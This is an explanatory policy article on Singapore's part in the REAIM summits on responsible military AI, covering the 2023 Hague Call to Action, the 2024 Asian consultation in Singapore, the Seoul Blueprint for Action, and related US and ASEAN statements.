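# Singapore and the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain

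## The Hague, 2023: the first summit and Singapore's endorsement

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Netherlands and South Korea launched the series in The Hague in February 2023, and later summits took place in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Companies, universities and campaign groups attend alongside governments. Each summit has ended with a document that states can endorse to declare political support without taking on a legal obligation. Singapore endorsed all three documents. It also co-hosted the Seoul summit and, some months earlier, a consultation of Asian governments.

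Military AI covers much more than weapons. Armed forces use it, or plan to, for sorting intelligence, managing supplies and repairs, attacking and defending computer networks, and suggesting courses of action to commanders (decision support). Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are one part of the field. States had a separate diplomatic forum for these weapons years before REAIM existed, and the Dutch decision to start another forum is hard to understand without that background.

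### Why the Netherlands started a separate forum

States discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms which injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2021 the Dutch parliament passed a motion calling on its government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. DutchNews.nl traced the Hague summit to that motion in *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023).

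The Government of the Netherlands (2022) reported in a June 2022 reply to an advisory council that states did not agree on whether a ban was needed. A growing number of states, along with civil society groups, wanted to take the subject to a different forum, as earlier campaigns had done with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But the major military powers had little interest in starting such a process, and the Dutch government was highly doubtful about any new treaty without them.

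A summit on military AI as a whole, ending in a political text, avoided both difficulties. It needed no consensus among the convention's members, and it required so little legally that the United States and China could both attend. Dutch officials may or may not have reasoned in exactly this way, but the broad scope was certainly deliberate. Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a university institute in Singapore, wrote in RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the two founders wanted a wider dialogue than the one on autonomous weapons. The Dutch did not mean to replace the UN talks, and the government promised in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, to take account of the expert group's work. When the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced the summit at the UN in September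 2022, its stated aim was an agenda that would ultimately lead to international agreements, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022). The summit's non-binding statement, which covered every military use of AI, thus grew out of a motion two years earlier about a treaty on one class of weapon.

Singapore also distinguishes autonomous weapons from military AI in general. In *Disarmament*, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the UN expert group the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons, and lists REAIM among its efforts on military AI in general. The Government of Singapore has told the UN that it became a party to the convention only in 2024, the year after it endorsed the first REAIM document.

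### Two days at the World Forum

The summit took place on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, business, civil society and research. The Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023* lists three themes: "mythbusting" (what the technology can and cannot do), responsible use in practice, and governance frameworks. Most of the programme was open to anyone who registered. The Government of the Netherlands' *Diverse programme international summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists more than 35 break-out sessions, workshops, interviews and talk shows, as well as an academic forum, a student hub and an exhibition hall for companies. Companies demonstrated robot dogs, while Amnesty International called on attendees to sign a petition against killer robots. Government representatives met separately on the second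 day.

The organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine did not attend, according to a Reuters report published in the South China Morning Post as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

In an open call in September 2022, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) invited outside organisations to propose panels, debates, demonstrations and training sessions for the summit. RSIS ran two sessions, both through its Military Transformations Programme. One was a panel on "the AI wave in defence innovation", which drew on a forthcoming book that grew out of a 2021 RSIS conference. Michael Raska, Simona Soare, Samuel Bendett, Jean-Marc Rickli and Wichuta Teeratanabodee described how military AI and its governance were developing in different regions. The same five led the other session, a workshop on trustworthy AI governance,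 in which policymakers and representatives of various countries discussed problems and possible solutions. The sessions brought Singaporean expertise to the summit, but they are not evidence of Singapore's official position because RSIS scholars do not speak for the government.

### What the Call to Action asks of a state

The government representatives agreed on the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action*, a four-page text of 25 numbered paragraphs. Much of it consists of general statements that AI brings opportunities and risks, that nobody can foresee all of them, and that everyone should share what they learn. Four of the paragraphs matter most for what came later.

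In paragraph 6 the endorsers note that AI can shape decisions, and they undertake to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when using it. This commitment concerns who answers for an outcome. It does not require a human to make each decision, so a commander could in principle be answerable for a strike whose target a machine had picked. Paragraph 12 deals more directly with how decisions are made. It stresses appropriate safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". That qualification can be read in two ways, and the drafters did not specify which they meant. It may be a warning against oversight in name only, since an operator with four seconds to approve a target can oversee very little. It may also be an allowance for systems that work too fast for people to follow.

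Paragraph 8 warns that a state that adopts AI too late may be at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it too early, without enough research, testing and assurance, may cause unintended harm. This paragraph probably made the document easy for defence ministries to support, because it treats delay as a risk. It proposes exchanging lessons on how to reduce risk. Paragraph 19 invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI. It sets no deadline or minimum content and does not ask states to report back.

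Endorsing this text commits a state to rather little. There is nothing to ratify and no body to check compliance. Its operative verbs are mostly "recognise", "invite", "encourage" and "welcome". The firmest promises concern human responsibility (paragraph 6) and continuing the global dialogue (paragraph 17). The endorsers stress that states must use AI in full accordance with their international legal obligations, but those obligations already bind them, and the phrase "international humanitarian law" (the law that limits how wars are fought, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants) appears nowhere in the document. Endorsement does create a public standard that other governments, and a state's own citizens, can cite when judging its conduct. Harjani's case for REAIM rests on this, because a binding agreement may not come soon, if at all, and until then restraint may depend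 on whether such processes can entrench norms.

Human rights experts and academics told the press that the statement was not legally binding and did not address AI-guided drones, "slaughterbots" that kill without human intervention, or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. They were right about the weapons but a little unfair about escalation, which the preamble lists among the world's concerns, although no paragraph proposes anything to prevent it.

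### Singapore's name on the list

Fifty-seven states endorsed the Call to Action, according to the official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Ng Eng Hen, then Singapore's defence minister, gave the same figure at the Seoul summit the following year (Ng (2024), in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*). Press figures were higher. Reuters reported "more than 60" and DutchNews.nl 60, although the latter also put attendance at some 50 countries. These were most likely loose early counts, since they date from the summit itself and later additions cannot explain them.

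Singapore and Malaysia are the only Southeast Asian countries on the list of endorsing states. The list also includes China, Japan, South Korea and Mongolia, but no South Asian state, not even India. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, asks how far states that want a complete ban on autonomous weapons would engage with REAIM, naming South Africa, Austria and the countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. The list partly answers this, as it includes Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador but not Austria or South Africa.

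There appears to be no public record of who represented Singapore in The Hague. The Dutch list names countries but not delegates, and when Singapore's officials later mentioned the endorsement, they did not say who had attended or whether anyone had spoken. Although Singapore co-hosted the next summit, it is unclear whether it contributed to the text it endorsed in 2023 or simply accepted it.

### The principles Singapore already had

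Singapore had announced its own national principles sixteen months before paragraph 19 invited states to write them. Opening a defence technology conference in Singapore on 12 October 2021, Ng (2021) said in *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* that the country had that year established "preliminary" guiding principles for its defence establishment, under which AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. The announcement took up one sentence of a long speech. A little earlier, Ng had asked whether armed forces can tolerate mistakes that are statistically very rare but that kill innocent people or set off irreversible consequences.

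The fullest public wording of the principles came later, in *Singapore's National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence*, which the government sent to the UN in 2025. According to the submission, defence technologists, military planners, international lawyers and policy professionals took part in the consultations behind the principles. Each principle addresses a particular risk.

| Principle | The risk | What it asks of developers and users |
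|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Emergent behaviour, when a system acts in ways its makers did not plan | Give each system well-defined intended uses; developers and users both answer for outcomes |
| Reliable | Errors or inaccuracies in a system's output | Test and assure the system to a level that suits its use; design it for consistent output and as little unintended bias as possible |
| Robust | Malicious actors who exploit the system | Design against cyber attacks and against inputs made to fool an AI; document development well enough that people can explain the system |
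| Safe | Failure where safety is critical | Make the system safe for the platform that carries it and for the people and equipment nearby |

Ng's 2021 speech listed the four adjectives without defining them, so it does not show that the explanations in the table existed in that form when Singapore endorsed the Call to Action. The explanations were largely settled by September 2024, when Ng told a ministerial roundtable in Seoul that the principles covered accountability for outcomes, testing and assurance, design against cyber and adversarial threats, and the risks of failure (Ng, 2024, *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*).

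Singapore's four principles overlap heavily with the Call to Action. Responsibility for outcomes corresponds to paragraph 6, and testing to the concern about premature adoption in paragraph 8. The exception is human oversight, since none of the principles mentions a person supervising a system while it operates or approving what it does. They are mainly engineering requirements and apply mostly to the people who build and test a system. Users are mentioned only once, as sharing responsibility for outcomes. The principles also don't refer to the law of war, though Singapore affirms elsewhere in the same submission that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law. On paper, paragraph 12 therefore went a step beyond Singapore's own published standard. Otherwise, Singapore was endorsing what the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) had already said it was doing, which must have been politically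 easy.

### A critic at RSIS

Five weeks after the summit, RSIS panellist Teeratanabodee (2023) published a critique, *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, that said the effort deserved recognition but found three faults with the document.

The text contained no concrete plans. She argued that inviting states to cooperate or write strategies was too weak given the urgency, particularly as South Korea was already preparing a second summit. The countries supporting the text could have promised to draw up roadmaps for themselves or their regions, and their progress could then have been checked at the next summit. Even Singapore would have had to do something new, because it had principles but had not published a timetable that others could follow.

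She also complained that the text treats military AI as one thing. Software that plans deliveries and a weapon that picks its own targets differ in what they can do and in how they can harm civilians, so they need different rules. In paragraph 7 the drafters recognised a need to assess the risks of different applications in different contexts, but they attached no distinct rule to any of them. Part of the reason may be the breadth that made REAIM possible. A document that covers everything from payroll to missiles and must be acceptable to so many governments will tend to include only what is true of all those applications.

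Finally, she objected that companies and non-governmental organisations did not help draft a text that repeatedly praises the involvement of all "stakeholders". Developers could have said which safeguards were feasible, and civil society groups might have raised human rights questions that officials missed. The Dutch government's letter to parliament fits her account, since its passage on early talks about the summit's political results mentions only talks with a group of 17 countries.

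The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action partly met the demand for concreteness and began to address separate uses by singling out nuclear weapons, though Harjani still found no guidance on implementation in it. The consultations before Seoul mainly brought in more governments, so they did little to address the complaint about companies and NGOs.

### The American declaration

The United States presented its own text at the Hague summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which reached its final form that November. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists Singapore among the new endorsers. Like the Call to Action, the Declaration is not legally binding, but the two differ in most other ways.

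The Call to Action mostly invites governments, companies and researchers to act, whereas the Declaration is for states alone and consists of ten measures for their armed forces. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains the measures one by one. It is an insider's account, not an independent assessment, because both writers worked for the US defence department and Steene helped to develop the text. Under the measures, states should take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI within the law, and here the text does name international humanitarian law. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications. Personnel should have enough training to resist "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation without thinking. Forces should be able to disengage or deactivate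 a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states say that they "will implement these measures", make their commitment public and release appropriate information about what they have done. This is much firmer than an invitation to write principles, although "appropriate" lets each government decide how much to disclose, and the transparency measure extends only to a state's own defence personnel.

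Singapore, unsurprisingly, found the Declaration acceptable too. Several of the Declaration's measures closely resemble Singapore's principles: explicit and well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, less unintended bias, and auditable documentation. Singapore was also familiar with American-led work in this area before REAIM. In his 2021 speech, Ng praised the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of like-minded countries that the Pentagon had convened, for promoting responsible military AI.

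The two documents also have different endorsers. By mid-November 2023, 45 countries had joined the Declaration, the South China Morning Post reported, and China was not among them. China had endorsed the Call to Action that February, while recommending that states pursue the subject through the UN. The United States hosted the first plenary of the Declaration's endorsers in March 2024, where they planned three working groups chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Singapore was not one of the chairs. In February 2024, it had hosted a REAIM meeting that China attended.

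## Singapore, 2024: the consultation for Asia

Few Southeast Asian governments and no South Asian ones had endorsed the Call to Action, and the Netherlands and South Korea wanted to involve more of the world before the second summit. In the first half of 2024 they ran a series of regional consultations, where officials from each region gave their views on military AI and how to govern it. The first took place in Singapore on 26 and 27 February. MINDEF hosted it with the Netherlands and South Korea, according to RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024). RSIS's Military Transformations Programme organised it with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts. Ng later said that his ministry had "felt compelled to support this good start", meaning the summit in The Hague.

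### Fifteen governments

Officials from the foreign and defence ministries of fifteen countries attended, including the three hosts, Singapore, South Korea and the Netherlands. In *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024), South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the other twelve: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, China, Japan, Mongolia, India, Pakistan, Australia and New Zealand.

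Six of these governments had not endorsed the Call to Action: India, Indonesia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. At a consultation, they could send officials, listen and object without endorsing anything. India was probably the most important of the six, as a nuclear-armed state with one of the world's largest armies. China, which had endorsed the Call to Action, also attended. The meeting therefore included China and India, which have a border dispute, along with Pakistan and several of China's rivals in the South China Sea.

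Five of Singapore's nine fellow members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, took part in the consultation. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar did not, although Ng told the Seoul summit that Singapore's fellow ASEAN members had taken part. Brunei later endorsed the Blueprint for Action.

Brigadier-General Frederick Choo, the incoming deputy secretary for policy at MINDEF, gave the keynote address. In the passage that RSIS published, he said that much work remained on AI governance and norms, and that countries had to be keenly aware of the risks if they wanted the benefits. "Strong governance necessitates an all-hands approach between nations, and within nations," he added. Youn Jong Kwon, the South Korean foreign ministry's director-general for non-proliferation and nuclear affairs, said in his opening remarks that the international community had to establish norms for military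 AI while weighing benefits and risks evenly. In the published summaries, neither man proposed a rule or said which uses should be off limits. This may have been tact, as the hosts may have wanted to hear other governments' views first.

### How a consultation feeds a summit document

The fullest account of the consultations is *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024) by Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who attended all five. It dates the Singapore consultation to 27 February. The day before, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue led participants in a forecasting exercise. Across the series, these exercises covered situations such as buying AI for surveillance from a foreign supplier, or making military decisions under tension and time pressure.

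Six questions then guided the discussion. States described their region's main challenges, what helped or hindered cooperation, and the difficulties of applying international humanitarian law to military AI. They also compared their own practices, suggested priorities for international talks and discussed what should come next. States exchanged national views and did not have to agree on a text.

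The next consultation took place almost three months later, in Istanbul on 23 May. An online meeting for Europe and North America followed on 30 May, then meetings in Nairobi on 6 June and Santiago on 14 June. South Korea, as host of the September summit, had the summer to turn the results of the consultations into a document.

Afina (2026) writes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that South Korea "crystallized" the views from the consultations in the Blueprint. In Seoul, Ng similarly credited the consultations with enabling REAIM to turn the Call to Action into detailed recommendations. Both claims are plausible, but Ng was speaking as a co-host, and South Korea helped to fund Afina's report. Neither Afina nor Ng traces a particular sentence of the Blueprint to a particular meeting. Most governments would have accepted the principles Afina mentions, such as compliance with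 international law and safeguards against malfunction, without the Singapore consultation.

### Where states agreed and where they did not

Afina found six points of agreement across the regions. States saw military opportunities in AI if they used it responsibly. They wanted its use to comply with international law and ethics, and they considered the human element key to accountability. They valued the involvement of companies, researchers and civil society, wanted regional dialogue to continue, and stressed training and technical help for countries with fewer resources.

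States agreed at this level but still had some serious disputes. Most thought that some degree of human judgement, oversight or control was necessary, but some argued that keeping a person "in the loop" was sometimes neither feasible nor desirable, for example in AI-enabled cyber defence, and that the commander would remain responsible in any case. The Call to Action's paragraph on human oversight had left the same question open. States also disagreed about the role of companies. Some thought that only states should make norms, with industry helping to carry them out afterwards, while others wanted industry and civil society inside the formal deliberations.

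Afina groups the differences under five headings: local circumstances, legal traditions, the ranking of risks, resources, and the desired "endgame". The last matters most for REAIM. Some states wanted a new treaty on military AI, some wanted to deal with autonomous weapons first, and others thought existing law was sufficient. Some liked the flexibility of talks outside the UN, such as REAIM, while others feared that such talks would undermine the UN's work. Afina argues that differences between regions need not be harmful if states understand each other's reasons. This is fair for differences of emphasis, but states that want a treaty and states that think existing law is enough cannot both get their way.

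### What the report attributes to Asia

Maritime security was the most distinctive topic of the Asian consultation. States wanted AI to help them guard their maritime borders, and autonomy was especially attractive because communication links are hard or impossible to maintain on the high seas. But a system out of contact with its operators must handle local conditions by itself, so Asian states insisted on rigorous acceptance tests, particularly for off-the-shelf equipment bought from abroad. They also worried about how AI would affect international maritime law. "Grey zone" operations, hostile acts such as cyber operations that fall between peace and open conflict, also featured prominently in the Singapore discussions.

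Asian states agreed that developers should build legal compliance into a system from the design stage. They also strongly emphasized realistic monitoring and enforcement, with advice from technical experts. Some, like some Latin American states, thought companies knew too little about the law. A firm whose systems support a war effort might count as taking a direct part in hostilities, which could make its developers lawful targets.

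Participants ranked the dangers differently. Some put misuse by "malicious" actors first, others harm to civilians, and others threats to nuclear and regional stability. They were also split on prohibitions. One group would ban certain uses because of their humanitarian impact, such as highly destructive ones, while allowing uses meant only to "neutralize" an adversary. The other group preferred to judge case by case and feared that blanket bans would sacrifice AI's benefits. African states generally wanted a united continental position and a regional instrument. Afina reports no such ambition in Asia, which is not surprising given who attended.

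The available accounts do not show what Singapore argued for. Afina names Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Costa Rica when she describes the Latin American debate, but she ties no position to a named Asian government. In *Dr Ng* (2024), Singapore's Ministry of Defence said of the discussion only that the fifteen countries had talked about the challenges of military AI and how to overcome them. There appears to be no public transcript or list of delegates, so nobody outside the meeting can say which states favoured prohibitions, or whether China and India contributed anything of substance. The call for acceptance tests resembles Singapore's own principle on testing, but it may not reflect Singapore's influence, since any country that buys drones from abroad has reason to want such tests.

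Harjani, in his 2025 paper for RSIS, thought inclusiveness was perhaps the consultations' most important feature, because smaller and poorer countries got a voice and a chance to reflect on their own positions. He suggested making the consultations permanent, and expected many governments to find it easier to pay for regional work than for a global body over which they had less influence. He wrote that Singapore was well placed to lead in Southeast Asia. Harjani coordinates the RSIS programme that co-organised the Singapore meeting, so he was partly judging his own programme's work. But he acknowledged obstacles, including ASEAN's preference for non-interference, which would make it difficult to work together on matters like legal reviews of weapons.

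### A separate consultation on autonomous weapons

A year later Singapore hosted another regional consultation with many of the same organisers, though it was not a REAIM event. From 11 to 13 February 2025, officials from sixteen countries discussed how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons, according to RSIS's *Asia-Pacific Consultation on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025). MINDEF hosted the meeting, with RSIS as partner. It was the last of four consultations in a UNIDIR project, after The Hague, Brasília and Pretoria.

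Ambassador Rena Lee of Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the keynote. She drew on her experience with the UN agreement on marine biodiversity in the high seas to argue that arms control could progress even on a technical and contested subject. After a day of panels, participants worked through four scenarios, including ones on land and at sea. They considered who would be accountable for an unlawful strike and whether safeguards such as self-deactivation or self-destruction would help. On the last day they discussed how to characterise these weapons and what an outcome document might contain.

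*Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (Afina, 2025) describes the problem of deciding when an attack begins and ends, which came up in the project. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants applies during an attack, but the duty to take precautions, such as verifying a target, also binds those who plan it. If a weapon circles for two hours before it selects a target, the attack might begin at launch or at selection, and the answer affects what the commander has to check and when.

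Across the four meetings, participants broadly agreed that humanitarian law and legal reviews of weapons were important. They disagreed on whether autonomous weapons are unlawful by nature, and on whether to clarify existing law or write new law. The project's meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so Singapore's own arguments again cannot be identified.

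### The ASEAN defence ministers' statement

*Military AI governance amid geopolitical rivalry*, by the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, observed that ASEAN had published guidelines for civilian AI in 2024 but had started nothing similar for military AI. ASEAN's defence ministers began to fill that gap on 26 February 2025, when they adopted their first joint statement on military AI at a retreat in Penang, Malaysia. They listed an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks (ASEAN, 2025).

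The ministers made four commitments:

- to promote accountable and responsible use in line with international law, and to ensure that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines";
- to narrow the gaps in AI between member states through training, joint research, technical assistance and transfers of technology on agreed terms;
- to build shared knowledge and capacity, including through ASEAN's existing military cyber bodies;
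- to encourage the expert working groups that ASEAN runs with outside partners to take up AI "where appropriate".

The statement is firmer than the Call to Action because it names international humanitarian law and recognises a need for safeguards that include "human judgement and control over the use of force". It also has the backing of all ASEAN's defence ministers, whereas only three ASEAN members had endorsed the Blueprint by then. But it sets no deadlines and creates no new body.

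The link to REAIM is weak. The ministers cited two UN texts but neither summit document. Singapore's Ministry of Defence reported in *Singapore Affirms Commitment to Regional Cooperation in Addressing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Ng had proposed AI as one field for closer collaboration. But the discussion paper Singapore submitted with Thailand was about protecting undersea infrastructure. Singapore clearly supported the AI statement, but there is no public evidence that it drafted it.

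In *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence*, Muhammad Faizal (2025) of RSIS interpreted the ministers' emphasis on inclusivity as partly about ASEAN's own survival, because rivalry between the major powers pulls its members apart and ASEAN's help with new technology gives them a practical reason to stay together. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025), he also urged Malaysia to cooperate with the Philippines, its successor as ASEAN chair, so that the work would continue after Malaysia's year ended.

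In his second assessment for RSIS, in August 2025, Faizal made more concrete proposals. He wrote that ASEAN should monitor the loss of human control, the pace of legal and technical guardrails, and cyber threats to the data that AI depends on. It could do this through existing bodies and let defence officials exchange views with ASEAN's civilian working group on AI. A maritime exercise might test sea drones and software that predicts what a vessel intends to do. The lessons could then lead to confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of drone deployments near maritime borders or a regional minimum for human oversight. As an example of the danger, Faizal cited the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, in which deepfake videos spread and both sides used drones heavily. Officials from both countries had attended the Singapore consultation fifteen months earlier.

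Researchers from ASEAN's defence institutes met in Thailand that month, and several wanted more definite rules than the ministers' statement contained. NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) records that Siti Nurnabilah Haji Abd Rahman, of Brunei's defence ministry institute, found the statement short on comprehensive governance and ethical safeguards. She proposed a code of practice for defence AI. One Indonesian presenter asked for a permanent working group and another for a binding code of conduct, but ministers did not have to adopt any of the researchers' recommendations.

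### REAIM returns to Seoul, May 2025

REAIM held its second consultation for the region in Seoul on 20 and 21 May 2025, with South Korea, Spain and the Netherlands as co-hosts. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025) that about 40 officials from twelve countries attended, along with experts from industry and think tanks. Vice Minister Cho Koo-rae told them that AI could cause instability or drive innovation, depending on how armed forces used it. In a new part of the discussion, states reviewed why they had or had not endorsed the earlier summit documents. UNIDIR also ran a tabletop exercise on buying and using military AI, as participants in the 2024 consultations had recommended.

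Singapore did not co-host this meeting or any of the other four in the 2025 series, which Afina says were held in Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Kenya, by contrast, hosted for a second time. Singapore's absence from the list of hosts is weak evidence that its interest was waning, since MINDEF had hosted the autonomous weapons consultation only three months before. The South Korean ministry did not name the twelve countries, so it is unclear whether Singapore attended.

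## Seoul, 2024: Singapore as co-host

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, after the consultation in Singapore that February. South Korea hosted it with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. South Korea's foreign ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). On the second day 61 states, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint for Action. China, which had endorsed the Call to Action, did not endorse the Blueprint.

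### What co-hosting involved

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the summit, and Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul chaired the ministerial roundtable. The foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) lists three plenary panels, 47 breakout sessions and an exhibition in a hotel lobby, where Korean companies promoted their products to foreign visitors.

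The other co-hosts seem to have had much lighter duties. Singapore, the Netherlands and Kenya sent their defence ministers, and the United Kingdom sent a senior civil servant. The Dutch minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke for all the co-hosts at the opening, according to *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Ng spoke as a co-host at a luncheon the next day. He also addressed the roundtable, where he announced Singapore's endorsement and urged the others present to follow. There appears to be no public account of how the five governments shared the drafting or the costs.

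The summit had several hosts to keep any one nation or organisation from dominating the discussion, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. Singapore and Kenya may have been invited to co-host because they had held regional consultations, but Chile and Türkiye had also held consultations and did not co-host in Seoul.

Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya, announced that Kenya would also join the Netherlands and South Korea in a core group behind the first UN resolution on military AI. She did not name Singapore as a member.

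### Who stayed out

Press reports put the number of governments that attended without endorsing at about 30, although 96 countries were represented and 61 endorsed, a difference of 35. The most likely explanation is that some of the 96 sent only researchers or company staff. MINDEF's *Minister for Defence Attends 2nd REAIM Summit* (2024) includes academia, industry and civil society in the figure of 96, and the South Korean ministry counted just "over 90" states at the roundtable.

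India and Israel also attended but did not endorse, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The foundation explains China's decision by suggesting that China may not want limits on military AI while it is racing the United States, and that it prefers UN-led frameworks to ones it regards as Western. Both explanations are plausible, but both were equally true in 2023, when China endorsed the Call to Action. The difference in 2024 was that the text was more specific.

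It is doubtful that China refused to sign because of the nuclear clause, though the headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) gives that impression. Two months later, the Chinese and American leaders publicly agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as Manoj Harjani noted in his January 2025 paper for RSIS. China may still have disliked the clause's wording, which is broader than what the two leaders agreed.

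Most of Singapore's neighbours also stayed out. Harjani counted only Brunei and the Philippines as fellow endorsers in Southeast Asia. Malaysia had endorsed the Call to Action but was not on his list. Five ASEAN neighbours had sent officials to the Singapore consultation, but by his count only the Philippines endorsed the resulting document. Pakistan, which had also attended, endorsed it.

### The Blueprint's three parts

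The full text, published as REAIM (2024), has a preamble and 20 paragraphs. Unlike the Call to Action, the preamble mentions international humanitarian law.

The first part (paragraphs 1 to 6) covers international peace and security, including benefits such as greater precision and better monitoring of arms control, and risks such as an arms race or a lower threshold for conflict. Paragraph 4 singles out five uses for particular attention, namely weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. This partly answers Teeratanabodee's complaint that the first summit treated military AI as one thing, although the paragraph sets no rules for any of them.

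Paragraph 5 comes closest to a rule for a specific use. The endorsers describe it as "especially crucial" that people stay in charge of, and take part in, every important step in "informing and executing" a decision about using nuclear weapons. "Executing" plainly refers to a launch, while "informing" could extend to the early-warning and intelligence software that a leader would use to judge whether an attack is under way, where an error might matter just as much. Four nuclear-armed states endorsed this wording: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. The organisers did not invite Russia, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

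The second part (paragraphs 7 to 12) is about implementation. In paragraph 9 the endorsers "acknowledge" six conditions for responsible use:

- AI applications should be ethical and human-centric.
- Their use must comply with national and international law.
- Humans remain responsible and accountable, and this "can never be transferred to machines".
- Safeguards should reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences, including those that come from bias.
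- People should stay appropriately involved in development, deployment and use, with measures for "human judgement and control over the use of force".
- Personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what a system produces.

The fifth condition is the most important advance on the Call to Action, which mentioned human oversight but not the use of force. The condition leaves open how much involvement is "appropriate", and the governments that had argued in the consultations against keeping a person in the loop could probably accept it. The ASEAN defence ministers used nearly the same wording about machines and the use of force in their February 2025 statement, although they may have taken it from a UN text rather than the Blueprint.

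In paragraph 10, the endorsers commit themselves to "engaging in further discussions" on developing technical measures, but not to carrying them out. The measures are rigorous testing and evaluation, verification and accreditation, national oversight mechanisms, continuous monitoring, training, cyber security and clear lines of accountability. Paragraph 11 encourages legal reviews and exchanges of good practice, and paragraph 12 adds that none of this should hamper research and innovation.

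The third part (paragraphs 13 to 20) concerns future governance. The endorsers want talks open to states at every stage of adopting military AI, and they commit to cooperating on training and expertise for countries that lack them. They also recognise a need for rules on how armed forces collect, store, exchange and delete data.

### Ng's case for early rules

At the luncheon, Ng asked the audience what they would have done differently about digitalisation over the past two decades. He thought governments would have spent more on narrowing the digital divide and made social media companies build in protection against misinformation. He said that governments did not act in time, that companies built their businesses on mass consumption, and that some would now say convincingly that "the horse has bolted". He said AI was growing just as fast and, as a proxy, cited a forecast that the market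 for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, would grow by more than 30% a year to over $400 billion by 2030. He argued that states should agree on rules early, because the consequences could be catastrophic and "even existential" if military AI went badly wrong.

He then said the main obstacle is that every country will want to use AI to gain an edge over its adversaries. At the roundtable, Ng added that even well-meaning countries with their own plans for safe AI would find it hard to achieve their goals without a global consensus.

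The comparison with social media is persuasive about the harm of delay. An army that has bought a targeting system, trained its officers on it and planned around it will resist a rule against it, much as a platform resists a rule against its source of income. But the comparison doesn't help much with getting governments to restrain themselves. They had legal power over social media companies, though they were slow to use it. With military AI, they would be limiting their own conduct, and no higher authority can make them do that.

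Military AI was also already in use, and Ukraine was deploying AI-enabled drones when its government endorsed the Blueprint. But Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR told Reuters at the time that going "too fast, too soon" created a very high risk that many countries would not want to engage.

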